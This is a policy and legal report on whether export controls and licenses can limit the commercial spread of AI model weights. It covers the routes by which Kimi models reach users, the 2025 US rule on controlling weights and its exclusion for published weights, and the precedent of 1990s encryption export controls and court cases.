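# Export controls and licensing as limits on the commercial distribution of AI model weights

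## Model weights, the routes by which they reach users, and who can restrict each

A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that a developer's computers adjust during training until the model gives useful answers. The weights are stored in files that anyone who holds them can copy. Some developers keep these files to themselves. Others publish them, and after that neither the developer nor any government can recall the copies. Governments and developers have therefore turned to rules on sending models abroad, selling access to them, and building them into products. Can such rules limit a model's commercial reach when anyone can still download it?

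The question of who can restrict model weights became more urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model not far behind the best American ones. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the Trump administration was reportedly weighing trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organizations signed a letter against broad limits on open models.

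### Open weights, closed weights and hosted access

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever the license terms. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and lets people use the model only over a network. "Open source" is a stricter label than "open-weight". *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes release as a gradient and notes that many people reserve "open source" for models whose developers also share their training data and code, which few do.

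Hosted access means using a model on someone else's servers without holding its weights. The customer's software sends a request through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and receives the output. Self-hosting means running downloaded weights on machines that the user owns or rents. Users can normally reach a closed-weight model only through hosted access, but they can use an open-weight model either way. Many businesses that rely on open models never handle the weights themselves.

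Size is one limit on who can run a model's weights. The weights of Kimi K3 fill 1.56 terabytes, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, an analysis of the model's release and license. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*, an advertisement from a company that sells hosted access, says that running the model is beyond most engineering teams. The claim is plausible, since Moonshot recommends a cluster of 64 or more processors. Meinhardt and colleagues describe small versions of models, with about a billion weights, that run on a smartphone.

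### Commercial reach and download counts

Commercial reach means how widely a model is used in paid services, business systems and products. Download counts do not measure this, though they are the figure commentators most often cite for a model's popularity.

Hugging Face runs the leading site for publishing open models. According to its *Models Download Stats* (October 2024 version), the site measures a model's downloads by counting requests for one designated file, by default a small configuration file. Requests that only retrieve information about the file also count. The site collects no information from users to produce the count. An automated test that fetches the same model every night would therefore raise the total, while a company that serves customers from a copy it downloaded once would add nothing after that first download. Third parties also post converted copies, each with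 its own counter. A copy of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on mlx-community's *Kimi K2.5* page showed 172,096 downloads in a month, counted separately from those on Moonshot's page.

Download counts can overstate or understate business use, so no simple correction converts one into the other. No better record exists. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that people can run open models on any sufficiently powerful machine, and that no central source records all of this use.

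### Five routes from the file to the user

People get model weights, or the use of them, by five routes: individual download, self-hosting by a firm, access through a third-party hosting company, embedding in a product, and the developer's own paid service. The routes differ in who earns money, whom a regulator can see, and what record the use leaves.

In an individual download, a person fetches the files from a site such as Hugging Face and runs them or just keeps them. Nobody earns money from the copy itself, though the developer may profit later from the attention. Interconnected reports that practically no one in the United States had heard of Moonshot until users found its open models good and cheap for programming, and that the company's closed first model had drawn a poor response. A regulator can find the download site but has no ready way to find the person, whose only trace is an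 entry in a server's records. A downloaded model can also stay in use even if the developer later changes the terms for newer versions, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a news agency report.

A firm that self-hosts downloads the same weights and runs the model for its own business. The developer still earns nothing, while the supplier of the machines gets paid and the firm saves the fees it would otherwise pay for a closed model. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. IANS reported that the rental platform Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both told the investigators they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. Yet DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it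 had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.

Evidence that a firm hosts a model itself is in its own computing bills and engineering records, so outsiders can learn of it only by asking. The House Homeland Security Committee recounted in *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) that the committees first wrote to two companies in April and then to DoorDash in July. Such letters work for a handful of well-known companies, but they are a poor way to survey an economy.

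A third-party host is a much more visible intermediary. It runs the weights on its own servers and sells access, often by the token, the fragment of text that a model processes as one unit. The host collects the customers' payments. Earlier Kimi licenses gave Moonshot no share of that money, but Interconnected expects Moonshot to obtain one for K3, whose license requires most hosts to negotiate. A regulator can learn from public catalogs which hosts offer a given model, and from a host's billing records who buys access to it. Hosting may involve more than one company. When K3 reached Foundry, Microsoft's platform for business customers, Microsoft handled billing and identity checks while Fireworks AI ran the model, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

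Embedding means building a model into something a company sells or offers under its own name. The company may host the weights itself or buy hosted access, and the model is again hidden from users. Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on US-based servers, and uses them both internally and in its product. Internally, one version summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. In the product, another powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

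A company that sells a product with an embedded model earns the revenue and is easy to find, but a regulator looking at the product may not know which model it contains. The company may also have turned the original into a derivative model by training it further, compressing it or merging it with another. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any disclosure of its origin. A regulator's ability to trace the original model depends largely on what the seller chooses to reveal.

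Customers of a developer's own paid service open accounts, pay the developer directly and send their requests to its servers, so the developer's records show who they are and how much they use. The customers' government can see a foreign supplier and payments to it. Interconnected observes that some customers will not let sensitive data leave infrastructure they trust, least of all for systems that a Chinese company controls. Server capacity also limits this route, and Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups in the rush after K3's launch. A developer with enough servers can make its own service the only route to a model, which Alibaba has tried by offering the most advanced version of Qwen only on its cloud.

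### Kimi K2.5 on all five routes

Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in early 2026, reached users by all of these routes within months. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* listing on Hugging Face showed 5.35 million downloads in April. Cloudflare's *Powering the agents* reported that the American internet infrastructure company ran the model for its own programmers and for automated reviews of its code, and announced that customers could buy hosted access to it. Microsoft had already added the model to Foundry on February 6 (Savage 2026, *Kimi-K2.5 Now in Microsoft Foundry*).

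In March the software company Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model embedded in its programming tool Cursor, without mentioning Kimi in the announcement. Users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, Cursor then confirmed that it had started from K2.5, and one of its executives said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final product. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reposted and dated to March 20 (Willison, 2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the work ran through Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership."

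Moonshot was selling access to its models throughout this period. *在K3爆火之际，来聊聊Kimi的商业化前景* (李, 2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports that the company's annual recurring revenue had passed $300 million by mid-June, a month before K3 appeared. A Moonshot executive said the API accounted for more than 70 percent of company revenue. These figures cover all of Moonshot's models and do not list K2.5 separately.

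### Who can restrict which route

The exporting state, the developer and the importing state, where the users are, can each restrict the distribution of model weights. An export license is a government's permission to send a controlled item or technology abroad or to a foreign person. A developer license sets the terms on which others may use, change and redistribute a model's weights. Sending a controlled item without the required export license breaks the exporting state's law, and that state can punish it. Breaking a developer license gives the developer a private claim, but the developer has to discover the breach and choose to pursue it. A company moving a model across a border may need both licenses, since neither substitutes for the other.

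| Route | Exporting state | Developer | Importing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual download | Can forbid publication, cannot recall copies | Sets terms for people it cannot identify | Has no company to inspect except the download site |
| Self-hosting by a firm | Has little hold once the firm has a copy | Can set terms, rarely sees the use | Can question the firm, or set conditions when it buys from the firm |
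| Third-party hosting | Can control the developer's dealings with foreign hosts | Can require a separate agreement | Can regulate hosts on its territory |
| Embedding in a product | Has little hold once the maker has a copy | Can require the product to show the model's name | Can require disclosure from the seller |
| Developer's own paid service | Can order the developer to stop serving foreigners | Can refuse or cut off a customer | Can forbid residents to deal with the developer |

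The license on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page requires large businesses that sell hosted access to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and requires the most successful products to display the model's name. Neither requirement applies to purely internal use, or to use through Moonshot's official products or certified hosting partners.

A developer's terms can also change what a government can do. Before K3, a hosting company could download a Kimi model and sell access without any deal with Moonshot. According to Interconnected's summary of his argument, former Biden administration official Peter Harrell thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the US government prohibit such use, because downloading open weights might count as an exempt transfer of information. Moonshot's attempt to earn money from hosts has made them easier to regulate, because a contract between a host and Moonshot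 is a transaction the government can block.

The importing state has much less power to restrict downloads themselves. Sharma doubts that a true download ban would be lawful in the United States. He notes that every restriction Congress had enacted by September 2026 worked through the government's own purchasing, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems.

The exporting state has the most control before publication, when it can still tell the developer not to release the weights. Afterward, its control is over the developer, including the developer's paid service, foreign contracts and future models. Control over future models may matter most. Sharma argues that countries building on Chinese models depend more on the next release than on the weights they already have. Sharma also reported that Beijing was considering export controls on the most advanced weights from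 Chinese laboratories.

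## US export control of model weights and the exclusion for published ones

The United States controls exports of commercial technology through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces. The bureau keeps a list of controlled items, and an item's entry determines where it can be exported without a license. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an entry for model weights in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments.

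Most of the rule concerned advanced AI chips. The part on weights was never tested in practice, because before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it. The rule is still worth studying because it set out a complete system for controlling closed weights while leaving open ones alone. That system relied on an exclusion for published material that existed long before the rule and remains in effect.

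### What entry 4E091 covered

The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations (single mathematical steps, such as additions or multiplications). China's draft export controls use the same threshold.

The bureau singled out weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. A model's design and supporting code are often public or easy to reconstruct, but without the weights they produce meaningless output. A foreign military would need thousands of advanced chips to train weights of its own. Someone who holds the weights can also remove safeguards more easily than someone who uses a developer's paid service, and a leak cannot be undone.

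The Bureau of Industry and Security used training compute as a stand-in for capability, citing a general consensus that, for a given design, more compute goes with better performance. It said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models below that level were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered them, so controlling them would have achieved little.

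Technical notes explained how to count training operations. In the simplest case, a model with N weights needs 2N operations to process each token of training data and another 4N to work backward and adjust the weights, so training on D tokens takes 6 × N × D operations. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, while training one with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26, which is above it.

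Fine-tuning counted toward the total, but collecting and cleaning data did not. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished too, the operations spent training it also counted. Without these rules, a company could have trained a very large model without exporting it, then used its output to give much of its ability to a smaller model that stayed under the threshold.

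### Who could receive the weights, and where

Exporters needed a license to send 4E091 weights to any country. Companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 allied destinations, among them Canada, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and 11 other European countries, could receive the weights without a license. They could hold them anywhere except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The bureau would start from a presumption of denial for everyone else. *The Parting Blow*, a commentary on the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that applications for the allied destinations had a presumption of approval.

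Eligibility depended on where the ultimate parent company was headquartered, so a French company's data center in São Paulo could qualify, but a Brazilian company's office in Paris could not.

The exception applied only if the facility storing the weights met security conditions. It had to meet the federal security standards required of cloud providers that handle the government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. The server area could not have windows. The facility needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system that brought a response within 15 minutes. The operator had to vet staff, run an insider-threat program, and keep the weights on machines that no other organization used.

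One condition dealt with slow theft over a network. Operators had to review every interface with access to the weights and cap the rate at which data could leave through it. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, access had to go through a narrow, well-defined API. For a closed model as large as Kimi K3, that threshold is roughly 100 kilobytes a second, which is slow for a modern connection. Operators had until January 15, 2026, to meet these conditions.

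The rule placed no new restrictions on hosted access. A customer in India or Brazil could still use the most advanced American models through an API, because the rule controlled only where the weights file was located. Of the five routes, it restricted foreign hosting companies and firms that wanted to run closed weights on their own machines, but not the developer's own paid service.

### Weights trained abroad and foreign staff at home

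Developers could easily have escaped a control limited to American-made weights by training their models elsewhere, so the bureau added a foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology. Weights trained outside the United States came under the EAR if they met the 4E091 description and the computers that produced them contained advanced chips or servers already subject to US control. For example, a Swedish laboratory that used such chips to train a closed model in Stockholm with more than 10^26 operations would have needed a US license to send the weights to a Brazilian company. Fine-tuning or compressing the model afterward, even on unrestricted machines, would not have removed that requirement.

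The bureau reasoned that nobody could train at this scale without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. This was the most ambitious and most fragile part of the design, because it could work only while foreign developers had no substitute for those chips.

American cloud companies also had to treat it as a red flag if a US subsidiary whose parent company came from outside the allied list rented servers to train a 4E091 model. They were supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights, and they risked liability for aiding a violation if they didn't.

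Export controls also apply inside the United States. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so a worldwide license requirement with no exemption for deemed exports could have stopped work in the laboratories. The rule therefore exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or an allied destination. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a San Francisco laboratory could handle the weights without a license, but the exemption did not cover visiting researchers or short-term contractors.

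### Two exclusions, one of which made the control shrink

The first exclusion covered published weights, whatever their size. It also covered a closed model derived from published weights if the additional training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives 2 × 10^25, but the regulation itself has the larger number.) Most fine-tuning would have fallen well within this limit, but some retraining is heavier. Cursor says it added roughly three times as much computing to Kimi K2.5 as was used to train the base model.

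The second exclusion exempted closed models weaker than the best published one. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal the weights of a closed model when a stronger one was free to download. Entry 4E091 therefore applied to a closed model only if its training used at least 10^26 operations and at least as many as would be needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, using the most efficient published methods.

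In January 2025 the second exclusion had no effect. The bureau knew of no open model trained on more than 10^26 operations, so the fixed threshold governed. If someone had later published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, every closed model trained on between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations would have ceased to be controlled that day. The threshold could only rise, because the regulation provided that P should not fall as training methods improved.

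The exclusion was not limited to American publishers, so a Chinese developer could have lifted a US license requirement by publishing model weights. If officials had been enforcing the rule when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the release would have removed the license requirement for every American closed model trained with fewer operations than it takes to match K3, leaving only the top models under control.

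There is a good argument for this design, since controlling something freely available elsewhere burdens exporters and protects nobody. Its weakness was that it measured operations, although the reasoning behind it concerned capability. Leading American laboratories have unpublished training methods. A laboratory with better methods could use fewer than P operations and still produce a model well ahead of any open one, and the exclusion would have exempted that model from control too. The bureau itself cited the difference in methods elsewhere in the rule as one reason closed models were ahead.

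The comparison would also have been awkward to administer, because the regulation measured capability by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" without naming them. Exporters could classify a model themselves, relying on guidance from the bureau or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could ask the bureau to decide.

### Why the bureau left open weights alone

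The Bureau of Industry and Security gave several reasons for the exemption, including that, as of January 2025, no known open model had crossed the compute threshold and the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. The release of Kimi K3 has since considerably weakened the second reason.

The other reasons were the benefits of publishing weights. Published weights let small groups study the safety of models and build defenses against cyberattacks. They also let small companies develop products that the large laboratories lack the expertise for. The bureau's example was foreign-language translation, where small firms had built many of the leading applications on open models. Published weights also let governments and independent researchers examine the risks directly. A more capable open model is, if anything, more useful for all of these purposes, though it is also more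 dangerous if misused.

The bureau described its decision as a balance struck "for now" and said the government would keep monitoring the risks. It did not rule out controlling open weights later.

Oddly, the rules therefore restricted private transfers more than publication. A developer with a large closed model would probably have been refused a license to send one copy to a well-guarded data center in Brazil, but could have posted the weights for the whole world, including China, without a license. The bureau added a line to its data-center guidelines confirming that nothing in them prevented intentional publication. Companies have a commercial reason not to use this loophole, because publishing their weights means giving up exclusive control of them, but a developer who wants to publish anyway can still do so.

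### When weights count as published

The exemption for open weights rested on an older and more general provision, section 734.7 of the EAR. In the version current on August 13, 2026, which eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* reproduces, unclassified technology or software is published, and so outside the EAR, once someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination." The section gives five examples:

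- subscriptions open to any individual who wants to obtain or buy the information
- libraries and other collections open to the public
- unlimited distribution at conferences, trade shows and similar gatherings
- public dissemination in any form, including posting on publicly available websites
- submission of a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or similar work, with the intention that it will become public if accepted

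Two kinds of material stay under control even after publication: certain encryption software, unless it meets extra conditions, and computer files ready for a machine to make a firearm. The government could bring open weights under control by adding a third exception. Such a control on publication would face free-speech objections like those that courts considered over encryption.

A file on a public website clearly qualifies as published if its license lets anyone copy and share it. Many open-weight models come with more conditions, and their status is less clear because the exclusion refers to further dissemination. An earlier version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 734.7 Published information and software* treated information as published when it became "generally accessible to the interested public." Since a 2016 rewrite, it has also mattered whether people may pass the information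 on.

#### A gated download

Some developers require visitors to log in, leave contact details or accept terms before downloading a model's weights, and sometimes to wait for approval.

Material available by subscription counts as published as long as any individual can subscribe, even though subscribers register and may pay. By analogy, requiring registration to download weights should not matter if everyone who registers automatically gets access. Letting the developer choose whom to admit is different, because the weights are then available only to the people it approves. By the same logic, weights could lose their published status if the developer screens out applicants by nationality, although a cautious exporter might think that the safest course.

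Some of the guidance universities give their researchers on these rules is stricter than the regulation. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* describes the relevant kind of website as one the public can reach "with no access controls." Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* lists "unrestricted public websites." Read literally, either phrase might exclude a site with even an automatic login. But these are campus summaries with no official standing, and they were probably not written with model weights in mind. The regulation's example of paid subscriptions is better evidence of what it permits.

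#### A non-commercial license

A non-commercial license typically lets anyone download a model but forbids using it to make money. Under the wording of section 734.7, a limit on use alone should not stop the weights from counting as published, because the test concerns dissemination. Someone barred from building a product on the weights may still be free to share them.

Such licenses often forbid selling copies as well. It is unclear from the text whether this partial restriction on redistribution is enough to defeat the exclusion. The same question arises for a license that allows sharing only if the recipient accepts the same terms. The better reading is that these weights are published, because anyone can still obtain them and give them away, which is presumably what the drafters cared about.

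#### A license that limits redistribution

The hardest case is a license that lets anyone download the weights but forbids passing them on. Taken literally, this is a restriction on further dissemination, so the weights do not count as published.

The argument against the literal reading is that it would leave too little within the exclusion. Copyright forbids the buyer of an ordinary book from printing and distributing copies. If every legal limit on copying counted, most of the contents of a public library would fall outside the exclusion, even though libraries are among the regulation's own examples. On this view, the words must refer to something narrower, such as a duty of confidentiality.

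But a file of weights differs from a book because the file is itself the technology. Copyright protects a book's wording, and a reader who learns a technique from the book is still free to explain it to anyone. Nobody can absorb a trillion numbers and explain them to a colleague, so a ban on copying the file is a ban on spreading the technology. That makes the literal reading stronger for weights than for almost anything else the section covers, and a developer who forbids redistribution should not assume that the exclusion applies.

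A term like the hosting clause in Kimi K3's license restricts the sale of hosted access but not dissemination of the file. A developer can therefore keep the most profitable commercial use for itself and still, going by the regulation's wording, have published the model.

#### Before publication, and after a theft

The exclusion for published weights does not automatically cover weights shared before publication. A developer who sends the file to a foreign hosting company a week before launch, so that its servers are ready, is exporting unpublished weights. The exclusion does cover some early sharing when the author intends the work to become public, such as submissions to journal reviewers or to researchers doing fundamental research, but a commercial launch partner does not fit either description well.

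If a thief posts a closed model's weights online, they might count as published, because the public can get the file and section 734.7 does not specify who must have made it available. The bureau seems unlikely to accept this as publication. It justified its strict licensing policy by citing the danger of such a leak, and its guidelines for data centers protected only "intentional publication."

### Three invented models

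Suppose officials were enforcing the January 2025 rule and matching the best published model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which would then be the effective threshold. An American company wants to send the weights of two closed models, Alder and Birch, to a Brazilian company's data center in São Paulo. A French company has trained a third model, Cedar, in France on controlled American chips and plans to post it on a public website under a license that lets anyone share it.

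| Model | Training operations | Weights | Destination | Result under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2.7 × 10^26 | Closed | Brazilian company in Brazil | License required, presumption of denial |
| Birch | 1.2 × 10^26 | Closed | Brazilian company in Brazil | No license under 4E091, because an open model is as good or better by the rule's measure |
| Cedar | 3 × 10^26 | Published | Anyone, including users in China | Outside the EAR once published |

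Whether Alder needs a license depends on the recipient. If the data center belonged to a Japanese company and met the security conditions, Alder could be exported to the same city without a license. The Brazilian company could also use Alder through an API, whoever owned the servers. For Cedar, the outcome depends on publication. If the French company kept the model closed and tried to sell a copy to the Brazilian one, it would need a US license.

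Now suppose Cedar has been published and is the best open model, and that matching it would take 3 × 10^26 operations. The effective threshold rises to that number. Alder, at 2.7 × 10^26, is now below it, so the American company can send Alder's weights to São Paulo without a license under 4E091.

### The rescission and the position in late 2026

Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Shortly before that date, the bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the bureau told its enforcement officials not to enforce it, promised a formal notice in the Federal Register, and indicated that a replacement would follow.

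An order not to enforce a regulation does not repeal it. As of July 2026, the Federal Register's record for the rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) pointed to an item on the government's regulatory agenda titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion." The item records a plan to repeal the rule, but the repeal itself requires a published notice. As long as the text of 4E091 stands, a later administration could in principle resume enforcing it.

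In August 2025 the White House said it opposed controls on open models. This is consistent with the decision to drop the rule, although the rule had exempted open models. By July 2026 the administration was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models. These would limit which models Americans may use and host but would not restrict what American developers may publish.

The rule for published weights is fairly clear going into December 2026. Section 734.7, as it read in August, excludes them from the EAR, and its exceptions for encryption and firearm files do not mention AI models. Someone in the United States can post qualifying weights without an export license, however much compute went into training them, and showing them to a foreign colleague is not a deemed export.

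The rules for closed weights are less settled. Under the non-enforcement policy, 4E091 does not in practice stop the American company in the example from sending Alder to Brazil. But unpublished American weights are still subject to the EAR, so its general rules on embargoed countries, prohibited uses and listed organizations apply to them. The Commerce Department can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

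## Encryption export controls: what courts and markets did with them

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software that people could already download for free. No completed case is closer to what governments are now trying to do with model weights. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The controls were meant to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, because American intelligence agencies depended on reading foreign communications.

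### A munition with a 40-bit limit

Until late 1996, the State Department treated most encryption as a munition, on the same list as weapons. A company that wanted to sell a strong product abroad generally needed the department's specific approval. The department could take as long as it liked, and no court could review a refusal. According to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the National Research Council's main study of the subject, the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to give the government a way to monitor and influence what companies built. Senior officials accepted that encryption would spread in the long run.

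An attacker can always try every possible key, and each extra bit of length doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. From 1992, mass-market software with 40-bit keys qualified for much lighter Commerce Department controls. The software had to use one of two named algorithms and prevent users from altering the encryption. Any public key it used to set up a connection could have no more than 512 bits. The National Research Council's committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise.

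Encryption with 40-bit keys gave little protection. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, broke a message to Netscape's online shop that was encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took him eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same with one $83,000 machine, which could try every 40-bit key in 15 days. At the same speed, trying every 56-bit key of the government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) would have taken about 2,700 years.

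In late 1996 President Clinton moved export controls on civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, under the EAR. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains that companies could then export 56-bit products only if they submitted a plan for products that let an authorized party recover a user's key.

### Export editions and free copies

Software companies responded by making weaker editions for foreign customers. Netscape and Microsoft shipped export versions of their browsers with 40-bit encryption. Others removed features. Kerberos, a program that checks the identity of users on a network, contained a little code for keeping messages secret. Most sites that distributed it stripped out all the encryption code, including the part that checked identities, to avoid trouble with the regulations. The State Department also asserted control over products that contained no encryption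 but had an interface that let users add it.

Meanwhile, anyone could get strong encryption for free. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email and files, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for several years and dropped the case in early 1996 without charging him.

PGP also circulated on paper. The controls exempted printed source code, the human-readable text of a program, but covered the same text on a disk. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it, so nobody had to export any software.

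Yet free copies did not bring encryption into ordinary business use. The National Research Council's committee thought that hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download strong encryption, but it concluded that the controls had done much to slow the use of encryption worldwide. The United States accounted for more than half of all information technology sales, and very few foreign companies sold products with encryption built in. Most customers used whatever came with their software, and the controls determined what encryption that included.

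The committee noted, however, that encryption was not widely used inside the United States either, where the export limits did not apply. Some of the slow uptake abroad must therefore have come from a lack of interest in security, but the committee could not separate this effect from that of the export limits.

### Foreign competitors and lost sales

Foreign companies began to fill the gap left by US export controls. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used algorithms stronger than DES. The researchers, from George Washington University and the security company Network Associates, judged foreign products as good as American ones on average.

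The count has limits as evidence of commercial harm. It covers products, not sales, so a free program with a few users counts the same as a bank's main security system. Some of the increase came from a more thorough search. Five of Mexico's six products, for example, belonged to a company founded in 1996 that the earlier survey had missed or that had since expanded. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

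The German company Brokat is better evidence, because the controls gave its customers a reason to buy from it. German banks could not get strong encryption in American browsers, so Brokat supplied it. A 1998 report by a Commerce Department advisory group, which Hoffman and colleagues reproduce, credited the company with half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. Brokat used encryption to win customers and then sold them other banking software, so American companies lost more than encryption sales.

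Industry estimates of the total losses were very high. A study sponsored by the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 large technology companies that included IBM and AT&T, estimated a loss of up to $60 billion in 2000, or 30 percent of expected American computer system sales. The San Francisco Examiner reported the figure in *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (1996). A Stanford University web page cites a lower estimate from the Economic Strategy Institute of $35 billion to $95 billion for 1998 to 2002, an average of $7 billion to $19 billion a year. The institute was not neutral either, since it joined a brief supporting one of the lawsuits against the controls.

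The $60 billion figure is hard to believe. *Export Controls* (Elwell 2000), a report for Congress, cites an estimate that all American export controls together cost between $10 billion and $40 billion in sales in 1995. Elwell also argues that lost sales overstate the harm to the economy, because the workers and capital behind them go on to produce something else, and he puts the economic cost at 5 to 35 percent of lost sales. But lost sales are what matter to a company shut out of a market, and they are also the better measure of commercial reach.

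The export editions created a security problem that long outlasted the controls. Many servers still accepted 512-bit export-grade keys so that old software could connect. In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks that exploited this, FREAK and Logjam. An attacker who could intercept traffic between a browser and a website altered their opening messages to make them use an export-grade key, even though both supported stronger ones. By then a 512-bit key was weak enough to break, so the attacker could read the traffic. FREAK relied on bugs in browsers and other software, while Logjam exploited a flaw in the connection protocol itself. The attacks also exposed American users, although the government had weakened the keys only for foreigners.

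### Bernstein and Junger

Two professors challenged the controls on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The source code took up less than four printed pages. When he asked whether he could publish it, the State Department told him he needed a license for the code, for instructions in English and for his academic paper. It withdrew the claim about the paper after he sued.

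In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority held that the encryption export controls were a prior restraint, a rule that requires people to get government approval before speaking. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of almost any other limit on speech.

The ruling depended on what source code is for. Programmers write it for other people to read, and cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. A compiler must translate it into object code, a string of ones and zeros, before a computer can run it. The government argued that source code differed from other speech because it could control a machine. The court replied that expression does not lose its protection because it also has a practical function.

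The Ninth Circuit then ruled against the licensing system on two grounds. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion. The procedure also lacked safeguards that the Supreme Court had required in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. Under *Freedman*, a censor must decide within a short, fixed time, courts must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor must go to court and carry the burden of proof. The encryption rules set a 90-day limit, but it no longer applied if officials referred the application to the president, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The Ninth Circuit did not need to decide whether the third requirement applied.

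The majority stressed that its decision was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it took no position on object code. Judge Nelson, in dissent, considered encryption source code a tool, because most people who export it want a working program and aren't interested in discussing the text. One of the two judges in the majority partly agreed with him about the code's function.

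The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* on September 30, 1999, less than five months after issuing it, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then changed its rules, and the larger panel never ruled on the constitutional question. Writers on AI still cite the opinion often, but it is not binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a license, but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a ruling that still stands, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

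Junger did not win outright, however. The Sixth Circuit said that national security could outweigh the interest in free speech, and that judges should consider what the code can do when deciding whether a restriction is valid. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way." The court sent the case back to the lower court to consider under the new export rules. Neither case settled whether object code is speech, or whether a licensing system with clear standards and prompt court review would be lawful.

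### The January 2000 rule

The Clinton administration had announced a looser policy on September 16, 1999, two weeks before the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion. The new rule, which took effect on January 14, 2000, let people post encryption source code on a public website without a license or prior review if they sent the government the web address or a copy by the time they posted it. The exemption applied only if the publisher did not require payment for commercial products built with the code.

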